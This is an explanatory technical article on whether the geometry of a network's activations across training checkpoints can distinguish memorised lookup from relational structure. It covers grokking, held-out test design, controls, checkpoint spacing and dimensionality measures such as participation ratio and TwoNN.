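# Telling memorised lookup from relational structure by the geometry of a network's activations during training

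## Lookup, relational structure and what activations can show

Representation geometry is the arrangement of the vectors that a neural network computes between input and output. Researchers measure it to find out how a network stores what it has learned, because correct answers alone often don't show this. A network that gets every training example right may store each one separately, as a phone book does, or it may arrange the examples so that a relation between two of them also holds between others.

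The phone-book method is usually called lookup or associative memory. The network stores each training association separately and uses its internal vectors only as keys, so any set of sufficiently distinct vectors would work. In relational structure, a given relation between items has the same geometric form wherever it occurs, and the network can apply it to combinations absent from training. Either method can reach perfect accuracy on the training set.

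### Representations, layers and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by a table of adjustable values, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the input is a row of tokens (words, fragments of words or abstract symbols), and the network keeps one list of numbers for each token position. Attention steps carry information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each position separately.

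A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs. A *representation* is the vector of hidden activations that the network computes for an input at a given layer and token position. The first such layer is the token embeddings, the vectors that replace the tokens. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), a review of work on brains and artificial networks, treats each pattern of activity as a point in a space with one coordinate per unit. A layer of 128 units therefore represents each input as a point in 128 dimensions, where distances and angles are as easy to compute as in two.

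Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the error on the training examples. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one of those steps. A researcher can measure how the points move during training by feeding the same inputs through successive checkpoints.

### Four items, two codes

If a network must tell the letter A from the letter B in two contexts, x and y, it has four possible inputs: Ax, Bx, Ay and By. It could represent them as four orthogonal unit vectors, which is a lookup code, or as the corners of a square, which is a relational code.

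| Item | Lookup code | Relational code |
|---|---|---|
| Ax | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Bx | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Ay | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| By | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) |

A linear readout multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. Here, a negative total means A and a positive total means B. When all four items are available for fitting, both codes have a perfect readout, with weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) for the lookup code and (1, 0) for the square.

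If we fit the readout on the x items alone, starting from zero weights, the lookup code gives weights of (−1, 1, 0, 0). The third and fourth coordinates are zero for both x items, so their weights stay at zero. Ay and By therefore both score 0, and the readout can't distinguish them. In the relational code, the x items differ only in the first coordinate, so the fit gives weights of (1, 0). These correctly assign −1 to Ay and +1 to By, although neither item was used in the fitting.

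The square succeeds because changing A to B gives the same shift in either context, with Bx − Ax = By − Ay = (2, 0). In the lookup code, the corresponding shifts are (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1), which are at right angles.

The example simplifies one from neuroscience. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys that had to keep track of an unsignalled context, and they contrasted randomly placed conditions with conditions on a square. A linear classifier fitted on some conditions and tested on the rest performs at chance for the random points and well for the square. However, no straight line separates Ax and By from Bx and Ay on the square, whereas the orthogonal vectors allow any grouping. The lookup code is therefore more flexible for a task with arbitrary answers. Bernardi and colleagues also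 point out that a suitably distorted square allows every grouping and still generalises well across conditions. Lookup and relational codes are thus better seen as the ends of a range, and a real network may fall between them.

### Why training accuracy cannot tell

The classic demonstration comes from image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception network on CIFAR10, a set of images in ten classes. With the correct labels and no extra regularisation, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. When they trained the same network again with the same settings but random labels on the training images, training accuracy was still 100%, while test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance level for ten classes. A larger Inception model fitted 95.20% of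 roughly a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can reproduce them only by storing them in some form. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result troubled classical learning theory. If such networks could express only simple patterns, they would have high training error on random labels, but only their test error is high. When the experiment randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly and learned whatever signal remained, with test error rising steadily as the noise increased. One network can evidently store exceptions and exploit regularities at the same time, while its training accuracy stays at 100%.

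### Modular addition and grokking

Most experiments that study the difference over time use a much smaller task, modular addition. This is clock arithmetic, in which sums start again from zero on reaching a fixed number *p*, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network receives each number as an abstract symbol, without digits or any indication that 5 follows 4. It trains on part of the addition table and is tested on the rest. The test pairs are held-out combinations, meaning that both numbers appeared in training but never together.

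The datasets are usually small. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses *p* = 97 and trains on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used *p* = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. Their network soon answered every training pair correctly but kept failing on the test pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

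*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave its name to this delayed rise in test accuracy, which comes long after training accuracy has become near perfect. Its most extreme example was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. But on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the entries used for training.

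The delay depends on the settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* notes that networks generalise without a delay when they train on a larger share of the table. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, such as weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step division run. The task is useful here because training accuracy stays flat while the behaviour on new pairs changes completely.

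Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explain how an arrangement of embeddings can produce that change. In their toy model, the network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, which outputs the answer. Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If the four embeddings form a parallelogram, so that E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same vector for both pairs, and once it has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8 it must also answer 14 for 5 + 9. The square above also has this property, since Ax + By and Bx + Ay both equal (0, 0). In the lookup code the two sums differ, so a decoder trained on one pair has no basis for answering the other.

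A circle is the natural shape for addition modulo *p*, which works like addition on a clock. Nanda and colleagues analysed their trained network and found that it places the numbers on circles, with number *a* at an angle of 2π*ka*/*p* for a few whole numbers *k*. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so sums that differ by *p* land on the same point, as modular addition requires.

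### The two storage schemes as formulas

Facts with no arithmetic behind them need a more general description. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, provide one, drawn from experiments in which networks memorised the connections of a graph. Write Φ(*u*) for the representation of item *u*, and suppose that the network has to give a high score to every pair (*u*, *v*) that occurred together in training. A lookup computes

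score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*), with *W* = Σ Φ(*a*)Φ(*b*)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all stored pairs (*a*, *b*). Multiplied out, each stored pair contributes (Φ(*u*)·Φ(*a*)) × (Φ(*b*)·Φ(*v*)). If the representations are orthogonal unit vectors, that product is 1 when *a* = *u* and *b* = *v*, and 0 otherwise. Stored pairs score 1 and all other pairs score 0. The facts sit entirely in *W*, and Φ is arbitrary: exchange it for another set of orthogonal vectors, rebuild *W* to match, and every score stays the same.

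Geometric memory, in its simplest form, has no such table:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*)·Φ(*v*).

Here the arrangement of the vectors encodes both the stored facts and wider relations between items. Suppose (*u*, *v*) and (*v*, *w*) are stored pairs, and *u*, *v* and *w* are unit vectors at 0°, 30° and 60°. Each stored pair scores about 0.87. The pair (*u*, *w*), which never occurred, scores 0.5, while *u* and an unrelated item at 180° score −1. The lookup would give (*u*, *w*) a score of 0, as it does any pair that was not stored. *Geometric memory* is therefore storage of individual facts in representations whose similarities reflect wider relations, including relations between items never seen together. The tradeoff is that retrieval becomes approximate, whereas a lookup is exact.

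The dot-product formula is an idealisation. A unit vector has its largest dot product with itself, so a real network needs some further mechanism to avoid answering *u* with *u*. Noroozizadeh and colleagues count organised vectors in any layer as geometric memory, so token embeddings that look arbitrary do not rule it out.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Lookup and relational storage are mechanisms inside the network, while memorising and generalising are kinds of behaviour, which a test on held-out combinations tells apart. Memorising often goes with lookup and generalising with relational storage, as in modular addition, but they don't have to.

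Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on facts it could only memorise. For each of up to 16 relations, they randomly matched 4,096 subjects one-to-one with attributes, so no fact helped to predict another. When the network was free to adjust its embeddings, it still stored these facts relationally, with each subject's vector close to a sum of components, one for each of that subject's attributes. A linear map fitted for one relation on some of the subjects then recovered the attributes of the remaining subjects almost perfectly, though the network itself had trained on all of them.

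As a control, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values. The network still reached perfect accuracy, though with 16 relations it needed at least 512 embedding dimensions, whereas 128 had been enough with learned embeddings. The linear map from subject embeddings to attributes now did no better than chance, because the random vectors held no facts and the rest of the network had to store them. Two quite different mechanisms had therefore reached perfect accuracy, and the errors of smaller networks were more informative about which one was at work. In networks too small to store every fact, compared at a matched accuracy of about 57%, the errors gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation 84% of the time with learned embeddings and 39% of the time with frozen ones.

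The opposite mismatch, generalising by lookup, is possible, at least in theory. Some questions chain several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer per step can answer every such chain by using a brute-force lookup table at each layer, with embeddings too small to hold the facts. Such a transformer would pass any test on new chains. Ordinary training seems unlikely to find this solution because, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue, long compositions of lookups are very hard to learn without guidance on the intermediate steps. The construction still shows that success on held-out combinations does not by itself establish relational storage.

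Measuring activations might provide information that accuracy leaves out. Chung and Abbott note that representations equally good for a task can have different geometries. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, argue that standard training metrics such as loss don't explain how complex abilities emerge, and look for an explanation in how the dimensionality of the representations changes. On arithmetic tasks, *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports patterns of similarity among the embeddings that are absent during memorisation but visible well before grokking, and proposes using them to predict it. When the embedding layer was frozen, the patterns never formed and grokking did not occur.

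The claim behind such work is that someone could tell from a network's representations alone, checkpoint by checkpoint, whether the network was relying on lookup or on relational structure, and when it changed from one to the other. This is a stronger claim than that tidy geometry correlates with good test scores.

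## Setting up the behavioural test, the controls and the checkpoints

To check whether activation geometry can distinguish memorised lookup from relational structure, a researcher needs a record of what the network can do, measured independently of its geometry. Without that record, there is nothing to compare with clusters that appear at, say, step 10,000. The researcher should therefore set up the behavioural test first, using questions that a network relying on lookup would get wrong.

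### Held-out combinations

The usual split for modular addition is random. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026), for example, shuffles the ordered pairs modulo 97 and puts half in the training set and half in the test set.

A test pair doesn't appear in the training set, but its mirror image may. 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 have the same answer, and in an even random split about half of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. A network that ignored the order of its inputs could therefore get about half of the test right by memorising the training pairs alone. Keeping both orders of a pair on the same side of the split prevents this, as does using only one order throughout. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) used only one order with *p* = 53 and reached a maximum test accuracy of 0.85. Using one order also roughly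 halves the dataset. When the experiment raised *p* to 75 to restore the number of examples, accuracy rose substantially, though not to 1.

Counting how often a network gives the same answer to (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) is not enough to show that it has learned that order doesn't matter. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) points out that a lookup table with perfect accuracy passes this test. Networks also do well on it just after initialisation, because they tend to give the same wrong answer to every input. The test is informative only on inputs unlike those in training, and only when accuracy is reported alongside it.

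Each part of a held-out combination must occur in training, because otherwise the network may fail only because it never learned that part. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) meets this requirement with an artificial language in which any of 50 tokens in class M can precede any of 50 tokens in class N. Each of the 2,500 combinations occurs once in the dataset, and 80% of the data is used for training. Every test combination is therefore new to the network, but each of its tokens appears in about 40 training combinations.

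### Paths and chains of facts

Noroozizadeh and colleagues set a harder test using a graph in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from one root. The network trains on every edge, so it has seen all the connections it needs. It also trains on complete routes from the root to the far end for 75% of the paths, and the test asks for routes to the remaining ends. To name the first node after the root, a network that only looks up edges would have to trace the path backwards from its end, up to ten steps, without outputting any of the intermediate steps.

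The test is designed to rule out easier solutions. Test paths do not overlap with training paths, because otherwise the network could splice together stretches it had already seen. All paths have the same length, so the network can't use short ones as practice for long ones. Once the network has the correct first node, it can find each later node by looking up the next stored edge, so accuracy averaged over the whole route would overstate what a lookup can do. In the strictest version of the test, Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore train and score the network on the first node alone, where a random guess among n paths has a 1/n chance of being right.

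A test can also be unfairly hard. Networks that learn that *u* leads to *v* often can't recall *u* when given *v*, so on large graphs the training data must include every edge in both directions. Otherwise, a network might fail to trace a path backwards only because it never learned the reversed edges.

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of facts, such as "the mother of the wife of *x*", using 40,000 randomly generated facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. During training, the network sees 38,000 of these facts both on their own and inside two-step questions, and the other 2,000 only on their own. It is then given four tests of 3,000 questions each. In one, both steps use facts from the larger group, so only the pairing is new. The other three use a fact from the smaller group in the first step, the second step or both, to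 check whether the network can chain a fact it has only seen alone.

Ye and colleagues also ran a finer version that excluded certain facts from the second step only. Training still included these facts alone and as first steps, so a failure to learn them can't explain a failure to use them as second steps.

The first step is open to leakage from training on single facts. A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so each position can use only the tokens up to that point. Suppose the input is an entity *e*₁, a first relation *r*₁ and a second relation *r*₂. The network computes the same vector at *r*₁ whether or not *r*₂ follows, so training on the single fact also shapes the vector used in the two-step question. Ye and colleagues conclude that success with an excluded fact in the first step is largely a by-product of this overlap. The second step has no such overlap, so it is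 the stricter test.

Natural text gives a model many more ways to answer correctly without combining the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together in documents, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. Sometimes a name contains the answer, as when a question asks where the University of Washington is.

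Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose first entity and answer never occurred together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. They then replaced the first entity with a vague phrase such as "the person", and discarded the question if the model still got it right. They also required the model to answer correctly about each of the two facts separately, and to answer the full question without spelling out the intermediate step. In an earlier dataset, 85% of the questions failed the co-occurrence check alone, which left them open to shortcuts. With all the precautions in place, measured two-step ability was about a third of what it was without them. For most models, the document collection is only a stand-in for private training data, but for OLMo, an open model, Yang and colleagues could search the actual training sequences.

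### A baseline in bits

Held-out accuracy shows when a network generalises, but not how much it has memorised, because a network that generalises well also gets its training examples right. Wang and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation with a second artificial language, simple enough that they can calculate the value of perfect generalisation exactly.

The language has 60 tokens, ten in each of the six categories A, B, C, D, E and U. Every string contains one token from each of A to E, in that order, with a U token either before or after them. A string's surprisal, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the network assigns to it. This equals the sum of the surprisals of its six tokens, each predicted from those before it.

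A network that knows nothing gives all 60 tokens the same probability at every position. Each string then costs

6 × log₂ 60 = 6 × 5.907 = 35.44 bits.

Now take a network that knows the grammar perfectly but has no memory of particular strings. The first token may be any of the ten U tokens or ten A tokens, so it costs log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. That token settles the word order, which leaves ten possibilities at each of the other five positions, at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, apiece. The total is

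log₂ 20 + 5 × log₂ 10 = 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits.

Counting strings gives the same answer. The grammar allows 2 × 10⁶ equally likely strings, and log₂ of 2,000,000 is 20.93.

Knowledge of the grammar can therefore save at most 35.44 − 20.93 = 14.51 bits per string. Tokens within a category are equally frequent, so the language has no other regularity to exploit. If the average saving on training strings exceeds 14.51 bits, the excess must come from memory of which strings occurred in training.

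A smaller reduction in loss doesn't rule out memorisation, since a network could get part of the way to 14.51 bits by storing examples. The network is learning the grammar if the loss falls together on training and held-out strings, and storing examples if it falls only on the training strings.

The size of the training set limits how far the average loss on it can fall below the baseline. Wang and colleagues trained on 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE sequences, each with every U token in both positions, which makes 1,000,000 strings. A network that memorised exactly these strings and gave each the same probability would have an average loss of log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits. No network can do better, because its probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The excess is therefore at most one bit, while the loss on held-out strings can rise without limit as the network gives them less probability.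 With this split, heavy memorisation should be much easier to see in the held-out curve than in the excess, as it was in Wang and colleagues' largest model. Training on a sixteenth of the sequences would allow an excess of up to four bits, but the network would have fewer examples from which to learn the grammar.

### Controls

A geometric measurement means little unless we know its value in a network that has learned nothing or has learned something else.

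The cheapest control is the same network before training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that a network with random weights can preserve or even amplify structure already present in its inputs. In modular addition, for instance, 5 + 9 and 5 + 20 share a token, so their representations may well be similar before any learning has taken place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how to turn such comparisons into a significance test. Compute the measure on *B* control networks, count how many score at least as high as the trained one, and take

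*p* = (1 + count) / (1 + *B*).

With 19 control networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.05. The same work lists random rotations of the representations as a possible control, but they are useless for most geometric measures because rotation preserves all distances and angles.

Shuffling the training labels works like Zhang and colleagues' random labels, but keeps the frequency of each answer. Any geometry that training then adds comes from storing examples. This storage may not be pure lookup, because Ravfogel and colleagues' networks stored randomly matched facts relationally.

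Freezing the embeddings, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, comes closer to forcing a lookup, especially if only one trainable layer follows. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks still fitted small graphs under those conditions, so the control shows that the architecture can perform lookup and provides reference values for it. The control is weaker in deeper networks, where organised vectors could form above the frozen layer.

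Shuffled relations separate the effect of a particular relation from the effect of imposing any grouping at all. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) adds a term to the loss that pulls together the representations of examples in the same group. One condition groups pairs by the value of *a* + *b* modulo 97, as the task requires. Another groups them by *a* − *b*, a coherent relation but the wrong one for the task. A third uses random groups with exactly the same sizes as the true ones. An effect that appears in all three conditions must come from the extra term rather than the relation. A version of this control that needs no retraining is to shuffle the group labels of the probe inputs and recompute the clustering measure.

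The extra term also makes the weights larger, and the weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) can change the timing of generalisation on its own. Howe therefore recorded the norm at every epoch, or pass through the training set. He then trained an ordinary run from the same starting weights and data, rescaling its weights after each step to match the recorded norm. If the norm were responsible for the effect, the ordinary run would show it too. This control works only in a network without LayerNorm, a common component that standardises the size of each vector, because LayerNorm largely cancels the effect of rescaling the weights.

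Finally, every condition needs several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. Howe's ten ordinary runs generalised after a median of 19,950 epochs, but the fastest took only 5,500. Averaging their accuracy curves would produce a gradual rise even if every run jumped, so the runs should be aligned at their own transitions first. Howe also used the same seeds in every condition, so that runs differing only in the treatment can be compared. Wang and colleagues varied the probe inputs along with the seeds, which helps check that a curve doesn't depend on one lucky selection.

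### Layer, position and probe inputs

A network with eight layers and three token positions has 24 places to measure, and some may look relational by chance. The choice should therefore depend on where the network uses the information. Howe's network reads the answer from the vector at the equals sign, so that vector and the embeddings are the obvious places to measure.

To find where the network represents the intermediate person, Ye and colleagues took the vector at a given layer and position in one question and inserted it at the same place in another. Suppose the vector comes from "the mother of the wife of *x*" and goes into "the employer of the brother of *y*". If it represents the wife of *x*, the network should name her employer. This worked mainly in the middle layers at the *r*₁ token, and they chose layer 5 of 8. But it hardly ever worked before the network generalised, so their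 choice reflects the later checkpoints. The information may be elsewhere earlier in training, which is a good reason to record the neighbouring layers too.

Because of the left-to-right rule, all questions with the same entity and first relation produce the same vector at *r*₁, whatever follows. If the probe set includes several of these questions, the cosine similarity between their vectors is exactly 1, which makes the cluster look tighter than it is. Only one question from each such group should count.

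The probe inputs should stay the same at every checkpoint, so that a change in the measure reflects a change in the network. Howe used 1,024 test examples. Wang and colleagues used 4,096 training sequences and 4,096 held-out ones, and averaged over all 20 positions and choices of the U token so that no single position or token could dominate the curve. Measuring both training and held-out inputs is useful because training pushes examples with the same answer towards the same output, so training examples may cluster even if the network has stored each one separately. Clusters among held-out inputs are better evidence of a reusable arrangement. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues also fed the network artificial vectors from the line between two category centres, where no real token lies.

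### Centring, scaling and sample size

Representations often share a large common component unrelated to the differences between inputs. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The analysis therefore has to use the same centring rule throughout and recompute the mean at each checkpoint, because the common component may drift.

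Vector lengths can also change during training. Cosine similarity ignores length, but raw distances grow even if the network only scales all the vectors up. Dividing all the vectors by one overall measure of spread removes this effect and keeps their relative lengths, which scaling each vector to length 1 would discard. Standardising each coordinate separately is riskier for measures of dimensionality, because it gives a nearly unused coordinate the same weight as a dominant one.

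Sample size matters most when measuring dimensionality. Fifty centred points can't occupy more than 49 directions, even if the layer uses more. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio, a soft count of the directions in use, is strongly biased in small samples, and offer a corrected version. A simple check is to repeat the measurement on half of the inputs and see whether the result changes.

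*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes an opposite bias when each point is an average over several contexts. The averages contain noise that spreads over all directions and makes the dimensionality look too high. This noise is larger when representations depend more on context, as they should in better models according to the paper, so the apparent dimensionality could rise over training for this reason alone. The paper's solution is to split the contexts into two separate halves and measure only the variation they share, because independent noise cancels out on average.

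### Spacing the checkpoints

A wide network trained on Noroozizadeh and colleagues' smallest graphs formed a lookup in two steps and a geometric memory in about 100 steps. A first checkpoint at step 1,000 would have come after both had formed. Early checkpoints should therefore be logarithmically spaced, for example at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where step 0 also serves as the untrained control.

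Later in training, the checkpoints need to be dense around the transitions, whose timing nobody knows in advance. For small networks, the easiest solution is to save often. By its stated dimensions, Howe's network has about 220,000 weights, which take up less than a megabyte, so saving a copy every 50 epochs over a run of 50,000 takes about a gigabyte. For larger networks, a researcher can find the transition in a run with widely spaced checkpoints, then repeat that stretch from the last checkpoint before it, using the same data order and saving more often. Measurements on checkpoints can't show the order of two events that both fall between one checkpoint and the next, a gap of 1,000 steps in the 557 OLMo checkpoints that Yang and colleagues examined.

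A claim about the order of events also needs a fixed definition of each one. Howe treats the training set as fitted at the first epoch with at least 99% training accuracy. The network counts as having generalised at the first epoch with at least 95% test accuracy, provided that level holds for three evaluations in a row, so that a brief spike doesn't count. Runs that don't generalise within 50,000 epochs stay in the analysis, recorded as not having generalised by that point, because leaving them out would make a treatment look faster than it is.

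Training should continue well past the accuracy jump, because the geometry may keep changing. Howe's runs stop 3,000 epochs after test accuracy settles at 99% or more. Wang and colleagues trained their larger models on the M and N language for 500,000 steps. The category structure was visible within the first 700 steps but later weakened.

| Choice | Reasonable default | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
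| Number pairs | Keep both orders on the same side of the split | Recall of the mirrored pair |
| Graph paths | Disjoint, equal in length, scored on the first node | Spliced routes and credit for single edges |
| Chains of facts | Exclude some facts from the second step only | Overlap with single-fact training |
| Natural text | Filter co-occurrences and guessable answers | Shortcuts that need no chaining |
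| Memorisation | Compare the cost of training and held-out strings with the grammar baseline | Mistaking learned rules for stored examples |
| Controls | Untrained, shuffled, frozen and norm-matched networks, with at least five shared seeds | Crediting structure with effects of the inputs, the loss or chance |
| Location | Choose by patching, and record neighbouring layers | Picking the most flattering layer |
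| Probe inputs | Fixed sets of training and held-out inputs, without duplicates | Changes in the sample, and artificially tight clusters |
| Preprocessing | Centre at each checkpoint and use one scaling rule | Shared offsets and growing vectors |
| Sample size | Repeat on half of the inputs | Biased dimensionality |
| Checkpoints | Logarithmic at first, dense at transitions, continued after the jump | Missed or wrongly ordered events |

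## Measuring dimensionality

The simplest geometric measurement of a checkpoint is the number of directions in which its representations vary. A lookup tends to spread items over many directions, which keeps its keys distinct, whereas a relational code can reuse a few directions for many items. If a network moves from lookup to relational structure during training, we expect this number to fall.

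Researchers measure dimensionality with soft counts, in which a direction with little variation adds only a little to the total. A strict count is no use in practice, because it counts every direction with any variation in full.

### Effective rank and participation ratio

Both of the usual soft counts start from a table of centred representations, with one row per input and one column per unit. The eigenvectors of the table's covariance matrix are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. Dividing by the total gives the variance shares, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ, which add up to 1. Then

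effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

Both formulas give *K* if *K* directions have equal shares and the rest have none, but they differ when the shares are unequal. For shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, so the effective rank is exp(0.94) = 2.56. The squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so the participation ratio is 1/0.52 = 1.92.

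*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank. The gap can be wide when many weak directions share the remaining variance, because effective rank is more sensitive to the tail of the spectrum, according to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is n, the top n directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance. In the example, the top two directions explain 80%.

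In the four-item example, centring turns the lookup vector for Ax from (1, 0, 0, 0) into (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). The four centred vectors have no variance along (1, 1, 1, 1) and equal variance in the three remaining directions, so both measures give 3. The square is already centred and has equal variance in two directions, so both measures give 2.

The dimension is still 2 if Ay and By swap corners of the square, but changing A to B then gives a shift of (2, 0) in context x and (−2, 0) in context y. A readout fitted on the x items would get both y items wrong. Dimensionality measures how many directions a code uses, not whether the same relation takes the same form in each context.

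Published values of effective rank are not always comparable, because the definition varies. Roy and Vetterli's original definition uses the shares of the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) mentions a variant that uses the squared singular values. In the example, using singular values instead of variances changes the shares to 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, and raises the effective rank from 2.56 to 3.58.

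### The decay of the spectrum

Another way to summarise the eigenvalues is by how fast they shrink when sorted from largest to smallest. If they follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ *i*^(−α), a plot of ln λᵢ against ln *i* is a straight line with slope −α. When α is 0, all directions have equal variance. As α increases, the variance becomes more concentrated in the first few directions.

| Spectrum | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
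|---|---|---|
| Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| Lookup code, centred | 3 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 2 |
| 100 directions, α = 1 | 39.7 | 16.5 |
| 100 directions, α = 2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The exponent also determines how much the participation ratio grows with layer width. With 1,000 directions instead of 100, the ratio for α = 1 roughly doubles to 34, but for α = 2 it never exceeds 2.5, however many directions there are.

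An exponent is meaningful only if the plot is roughly straight, and its value depends on which eigenvalues the analyst includes in the fit. A network that places numbers on a few circles should have a handful of large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop, which no single exponent describes, so the soft counts are the better choice for modular addition.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Soft counts can overstate the dimension of a curved arrangement. Points on a circle span two directions, but from any point you can move along the circle only forwards or backwards, so the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions of variation near a given point, is 1.

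The usual estimator is TwoNN, which Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, built from the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours, *r*₁ and *r*₂. The nearest neighbour must lie somewhere within the distance *r*₂. If the points are evenly scattered on that scale, the chance that it lies within half that distance is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a plane and (1/2)^*d* in *d* dimensions. In general, the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds a given value with probability μ^(−*d*). If F(μ) is the proportion of points with a ratio no larger than μ, then F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−*d*), and so

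*d* = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ.

The density of the points cancels out. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Remove duplicate representations and compute the distance between every remaining pair.
2. Find *r*₁ and *r*₂ for each point.
3. Compute μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ for each point.
4. Sort the *N* ratios from smallest to largest and set F = *i*/*N* for the *i*-th.
5. Discard the largest 10% and fit a straight line through the origin to the values of −ln(1 − F) plotted against ln μ. The slope is the estimated dimension.

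Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios matters when the data contain outliers. On a heavy-tailed dataset with 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without that 10%.

These steps give one number for the whole dataset. *Less is More* (2025), a study of language models, applies the estimator to each representation's neighbourhood, usually its nearest 64 or 128 points, and averages the results. This allows for regions with different dimensions.

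TwoNN assumes that the points are randomly scattered, which may fail when a network's activations are very orderly. If points are evenly spaced on a circle, each has two equally close nearest neighbours, so all the ratios are 1, ln μ is 0 and the slope is infinite. The corners of the square have the same problem. In modular addition, the embeddings of the numbers could be almost this regular after grokking, so hidden vectors for a large sample of pairs are probably safer to use.

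### Sample size, outlying directions and noise

For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the effect of a small sample. With *P* inputs and *Q* units sampled from a larger population,

1/measured ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/true.

A true dimension of 50, measured with 200 inputs and 100 units, would come out at about 29. In an artificial network the researcher can record every unit in the layer, so only the bias from the limited number of inputs needs correcting. This bias is worse for high dimensions. With 100 inputs, true dimensions of 50 and 200 would come out at about 33 and 67, so a fourfold difference would look twofold.

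The bias arises because the sums in the participation ratio include terms in which the same input or unit appears twice. The corrected version leaves those terms out. Chun and colleagues tried it on the language model Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected values were far too low, but they still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. A fixed set of probe inputs should likewise show whether dimensionality rises or falls during training more reliably than it shows how large the dimensionality is.

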